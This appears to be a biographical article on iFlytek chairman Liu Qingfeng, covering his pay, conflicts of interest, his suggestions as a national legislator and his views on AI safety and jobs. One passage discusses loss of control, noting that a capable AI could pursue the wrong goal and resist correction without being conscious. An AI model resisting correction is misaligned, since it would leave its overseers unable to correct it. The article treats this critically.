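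### Other posts and pay

Liu holds several posts outside the listed company. He has chaired the health subsidiary since December 2021 and Lingyang, an industrial internet company, since September 2022. He is a director of two smaller firms, one in biotechnology. He is an adjunct professor at USTC, where he supervises doctoral students. He also directs the national engineering centre for speech and language processing that iFlytek runs, and heads two industry alliances, one for speech technology and one for AI.

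Liu's clearest conflict of interest comes from his role at Anhui Yanzhi, where he has been executive director since its founding in December 2019. Anhui Yanzhi and its subsidiaries were iFlytek's second-largest supplier in 2025, with sales to it of RMB 548 million. Liu also sat on iFlytek's three-member audit committee, which in April 2025 approved the year's expected dealings with related companies. The other two members were independent directors, and iFlytek says all its independent directors review major decisions separately.

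iFlytek paid Liu RMB 4.1 million before tax in 2025. Its pay rules set a much higher figure for the chairman and president: 2% of net profit plus 4% of the increase in net profit over the year before.

| Part of the formula | Calculation (RMB million) | Result (RMB million) |
|---|---|---|
| Basic pay | 2% of 839.4 | 16.8 |
| Performance pay | 4% of 279.2 | 11.2 |
| **Total** | | **28.0** |

The company says Liu and Wu, who received RMB 3 million, asked for less because of its stage of development and to leave more for its best-rated employees. It does not make clear whether the RMB 28.0 million was due to each of them or to both together. Liu took a large cut in either case, but the formula is generous because it counts state grants and other one-off items as profit. Without them, it would have produced RMB 8.3 million.

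The board's proposed 2025 dividend of RMB 0.10 a share would pay Liu RMB 12.8 million before tax on his shares, about three times his salary.

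## National People's Congress deputy and holder of state honours

Liu has sat in China's national legislature, the National People's Congress (NPC), for most of the time he has run iFlytek. He became a deputy in 2003, when he was about 30, and has served in five consecutive five-year congresses, from the 10th to the current 14th.

### How a deputy's seat works

NPC deputies are elected indirectly, most of them by provincial people's congresses, in Liu's case presumably Anhui's. The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Deputies* (2025) sets out what deputies may do. The congress last amended this law on 11 March 2025, and according to Wei's *Law on the Delegates to the National People's Congress* (2025), the new version took effect the next day.

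Deputies keep their ordinary jobs. While the congress is sitting, usually for a week or two in March, they must put its work first, and their employers must pay them as normal. They have legal immunity for what they say and how they vote at its meetings. The police may not arrest a deputy without permission from the congress's presidium or, between sessions, its Standing Committee.

A deputy can submit a motion or a suggestion. A motion (议案) needs other deputies' support and must concern something within the congress's own powers. Its sponsors must set out its purpose, their reasons and a plan, and the presidium decides whether to put it on the agenda. A deputy can make a suggestion (建议) alone, about any part of the state's work. Suggestions never go to a vote. Congress staff send each one to the state body responsible, which must reply within three months, or within six if the matter is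 difficult, but doesn't have to agree.

Deputies made 9,160 suggestions at the 2025 session, according to Kong (2026), in *How are deputies’ suggestions handled?*. The congress has just under 3,000 members, so that is about three per deputy. Kong, a senior official in the office that manages suggestions, says that a meeting on 26 March assigned them to 211 bodies, an average of more than 40 each. Replies were therefore due by late June, or late September for the hardest.

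### Liu's suggestions from 2022 to 2026

Liu made eight suggestions in 2022, all about AI in education, health and elderly care. According to China Daily's *Suggestions and proposals from tech entrepreneurs* (2022), he wanted schools to use more digital teaching devices, which he linked to the government's campaign against heavy homework and private tutoring. He also proposed companion robots to ease the shortage of nursing staff. Another suggestion concerned screening teenagers for depression. Zhang (2022), on the business site EqualOcean, adds that Liu wanted public finance departments, schools and families to set aside money for the teaching devices. He thought AI could also help manage chronic illness and get hospitals to accept one another's test results, and he urged other places to copy what had worked in Anhui.

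In March 2023 he turned to large language models, calling for faster work on Chinese ones so that more industries and people could benefit, according to China Daily's *NPC deputy calls for more efforts toward China's large language models* (2023).

A year later he asked for a national plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do many kinds of task. Global Times' *China ought to formulate AGI development plan* (2024) reports that his proposal had nine measures, including help from local governments, joint work on multilingual models with countries in China's Belt and Road Initiative, and five years of special projects on computing power, data and algorithms. Global Times calls the proposal a motion, but it was more likely a suggestion, since the article mentions no other deputy behind it.

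The plan was mainly about catching up with the United States. Liu said China lagged in key areas and should concentrate national resources on closing the gap. He also wanted the plan to cover law and ethics, but China Daily's *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (2024) puts them last in a list that starts with computing power and data sharing.

In 2025 Liu asked for special funding for companies that develop Chinese AI chips or train language models on them. *LLMs using domestic chips need of hour* (Ma, 2025) reports that Liu considered such models an urgent need. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) adds that he wanted the government to encourage state-owned companies to buy them first. He also suggested adding AI skills to the national curriculum.

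He also addressed "hallucination", the false output of language models. A model can produce a fluent but false statement, which people then publish and later models may learn from. According to SHINE's *The slippery slope*, Liu proposed a trusted, regularly updated database of sources with credibility labels. He urged regulators and technology platforms to build systems to manage false data and to clear it out regularly.

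China Daily reports that in 2025 Zhou Hongyi, the founder of the security company 360 and a member of China's national political advisory body, asked regulators to tolerate some hallucinations so as not to limit creativity. Liu's proposal was stricter, but it dealt with the data around the models. As SHINE describes it, the proposal set no accuracy standard for models to meet before release.

Liu proposed a standard for AI health products in 2026, and 郑 and 杨 (2026) interviewed him during that year's session for *AI将成为全民智能助手*. He wanted entry rules for AI "family doctors" and health assistants that would cover data security and accuracy, followed by continuous checks on the products' performance. Further rules would specify where people could use them, by what procedure and who was responsible. He also wanted the state to include AI services in its basic public health package, and to fund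 a national project and trials on rare diseases.

That year he also proposed teaching AI at every stage of education. For "one-person companies", whose owners use AI in place of staff, he proposed simpler registration, suitable taxes and finance, and subsidised computing and software. But six months later, at iFlytek's recruitment talks at Tsinghua and Peking universities, he told students that 99.9% of ventures in which one person uses AI for everything from finance to sales would fail. By that estimate, most of the subsidised firms would not last, though the subsidies could still be worthwhile for the few that succeed.

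### Did the government act on them?

It is hard to credit Liu with any particular policy because the newspapers reported his suggestions during the March sessions, before any official body had to answer. They also do not name the ministries that received the suggestions, since congress staff choose the recipients later.

Similarity between Liu's proposals and government policy is little evidence that he influenced it. The government announced its AI Plus initiative, a programme to spread AI through the economy, on 5 March 2024, the same day that Global Times reported Liu's AGI plan. His plan already referred to the initiative, so he was building on government policy.

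In a more recent case, Liu told National Business Daily on 22 October 2026 that his "No. 1 suggestion" of the year had been a social safety net for people who lose their work. The next day, the State Council's general office published an opinion on AI and employment, in which it told officials to slow the replacement of workers and to be cautious about AI in labour-intensive industries. The opinion, however, was mainly about keeping people in work. Many people were also worried about AI and jobs by then, so the shared subject is not enough to credit Liu with the opinion.

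### What Liu means by safe AI

In a November 2026 essay for People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, Liu argued that AI needs a technical base under Chinese control and that companies have to build safeguards into their products and working procedures. The news site china.com carried the essay as *科大讯飞刘庆峰：在自主可控的技术底座上持续创新，推动安全可信AI应用* (人民日报, 2026).

By control he means more than Chinese chips. In the October interview he listed four requirements:

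- Chinese hardware that can train models as well as run them.
- Command of the algorithms, with the ability to keep improving them.
- The ability to collect and clean data independently, without relying on distillation (training on another model's output).
- Products that combine hardware and software for particular industries.

This would protect a hospital or ministry from losing its system if a foreign government cut off supplies, but it would not make the system's answers more reliable. A model trained on Huawei chips can still produce false statements. Liu's essay treats control and trustworthiness as parts of one programme, but a country could have either without the other.

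To make AI more reliable, Liu says developers should decide in advance which data a system may use, which actions need a person's confirmation and which judgements an expert must review. They should also make it possible to trace what went wrong. His main example is iFlytek's medical assistant, which leaves the final decision to the doctor. He says AI may mark pupils' homework only if its explanations are accurate, its content is suitable and their information is protected.

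Expert review is the most demanding of these. Liu told the students in September that a model can do 95% to 99% of the basic work, but that highly skilled people must check the critical remainder, because errors in medicine, energy, the armed forces or space could do serious harm. Nobody knows in advance where the errors are, so a doctor has to look for them in everything the system produces, and one who has seen hundreds of correct suggestions may stop looking. Liu's answer is for students to learn enough mathematics and science to judge a model's output for themselves. This would make reviewers more competent but do less to prevent fatigue.

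His approach to data appears in the Spark-X2.6 model, which iFlytek presented in October 2026. Part of the model runs on the user's phone or computer and the rest runs in the cloud. A program assesses how hard a task is, what the device can handle and how sensitive the data is, then keeps the task on the device, sends it to the cloud or divides it between them. The device can remove sensitive details before anything leaves it.

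iFlytek says the program chooses correctly 96.1% of the time, so it gets about four tasks in a hundred wrong. An easy task that goes to the cloud wastes a little money, but a confidential one that goes there defeats the purpose. The company's figure does not separate the two kinds of error.

Liu also supports labels on AI-generated content. China IPR, the commerce ministry's intellectual property site, quotes him as saying that anyone may use such content but "it must be strictly labeled".

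### Loss of control, misuse and jobs

The People's Daily essay does not discuss loss of control, but Liu addressed it in the October interview. He said that fears of AI completely escaping human control had no basis at present. He believed that today's systems had no self-awareness, and that those that seemed to rewrite their own code were following human instructions within limits set by people. He did not rule out a later change. He said developers had improved models over the past year mainly by adding size and data, and it was too early to tell whether adding more would produce something like self-awareness.

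Liu puts too much weight on self-awareness here. Researchers concerned about loss of control mostly worry that a very capable system could pursue the wrong goal and resist correction, which it could do without being conscious. His point about limits is better, but it is reassuring only if the limits hold.

He was more worried about people misusing AI. He said that someone with unrestricted use of a very powerful model could attack computer systems or steal a bank's secrets, so government had to keep up.

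He considered AI's effect on jobs more urgent than loss of control over AI. He expected that within five years, or ten at most, 10% to 20% of people would be able to produce everything society needs. He suggested a safety net, and said the government might also cut the working week from five days to three and the working day from eight hours to four so that more people could keep a job. He added that it might also have to count new activities as work, and mentioned paying people to exercise or sing well.

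Liu gave no calculation for the forecast, and it is hard to reconcile with his warning to students that experts must still check what the models do. He may be right that governments should prepare for large job losses, but the figures look like a guess. They also suit someone who sells AI, since they depend on AI working extremely well.

### Does he use the seat to help iFlytek?

Many of Liu's suggestions would help his own company, because he asks the state to pay for or promote things that iFlytek sells.

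| Year | What Liu asked for | iFlytek's interest |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Money for digital teaching devices | It sells classroom screens and tablets |
| 2022 | Wider use of Anhui's methods | It had tested its medical assistant in Anhui since 2018 |
| 2023 | Faster work on Chinese language models | It released Spark two months later |
| 2025 | State companies to buy models built on Chinese chips first | It trains Spark on Huawei chips |
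| 2026 | AI services in the public health package | Its assistant was already in 806 counties and districts |

Liu's 2025 request raises the clearest conflict of interest. If Spark is, as iFlytek claims, the only mainstream model trained wholly on Chinese chips, Liu was asking state-owned companies to favour a group of products in which his own was the most prominent.

iFlytek also helps to publicise his work as a deputy. It sent Global Times the document describing his 2024 proposal, together with a separate statement about its own language models.

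The case for Liu is that deputies are supposed to draw on their professional experience. By law, they keep their regular jobs and must base their suggestions on real conditions and problems. Liu has trained models on Chinese chips, so he knows what is missing. He told National Business Daily that most Chinese companies only run finished models on domestic hardware, so there are few shared tools for training. A mathematical task that takes a month to verify on Nvidia chips might be only 80% done after half a year on Chinese ones. Public money could plausibly help fix this, and competitors would benefit too. Liu makes his requests openly, under his company's name, and officials can turn them down.

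Under the law, deputies may not interfere in bidding or "engage in disguised commercial activities for personal gain". Publicly requesting a general policy is very different from fixing a tender, and nothing in Liu's suggestions amounts to a breach. But the law does not require deputies to declare a business interest before making a suggestion, or to leave the subject to someone else.

The defence is therefore adequate on legality, but it doesn't make his advice independent. His account of the technical problems deserves attention, while his requests for subsidies and purchases are best read as informed lobbying. The safety net is different, because iFlytek would gain little from it directly. His entry rules for medical AI would bind iFlytek, but they could also help it by keeping out newer companies that found the tests harder to afford.

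### Two personal honours

Liu personally holds two state honours, which are awards that the Communist Party or the government gives for service to the country.

In October 2018 Liu appeared on a list of 100 outstanding private entrepreneurs from China's forty years of reform. The Party's United Front Work Department, which manages relations with groups outside the Party, compiled the list with the All-China Federation of Industry and Commerce, the official body for private business. This was a separate and lesser honour than the "reform pioneer" medals that the Party and government gave that December to 100 people from many walks of life.

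In November 2020 Liu became a National Model Worker. The Party's Central Committee and the State Council give this title, usually every five years, for outstanding work in any occupation, from factory jobs to management. It ranks well above a place on the 2018 list but is less exclusive, because almost 2,500 people received honours that year, including the "advanced workers" who hold the equivalent title in public institutions.

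Neither is a national medal. Under a separate Chinese law, the NPC's Standing Committee chooses who receives those medals and the president confers them. The highest, the Medal of the Republic, has gone to only a few people.

Liu shares most of his scientific prizes, including the state technology award that iFlytek dates to 2003 and the invention award of 2005. He acknowledged this in September 2026, when he told students that his team had won an international paper prize and the Chinese Academy of Sciences' highest award. The team prizes are better evidence of the technology's quality, because the personal honours reward his whole career.
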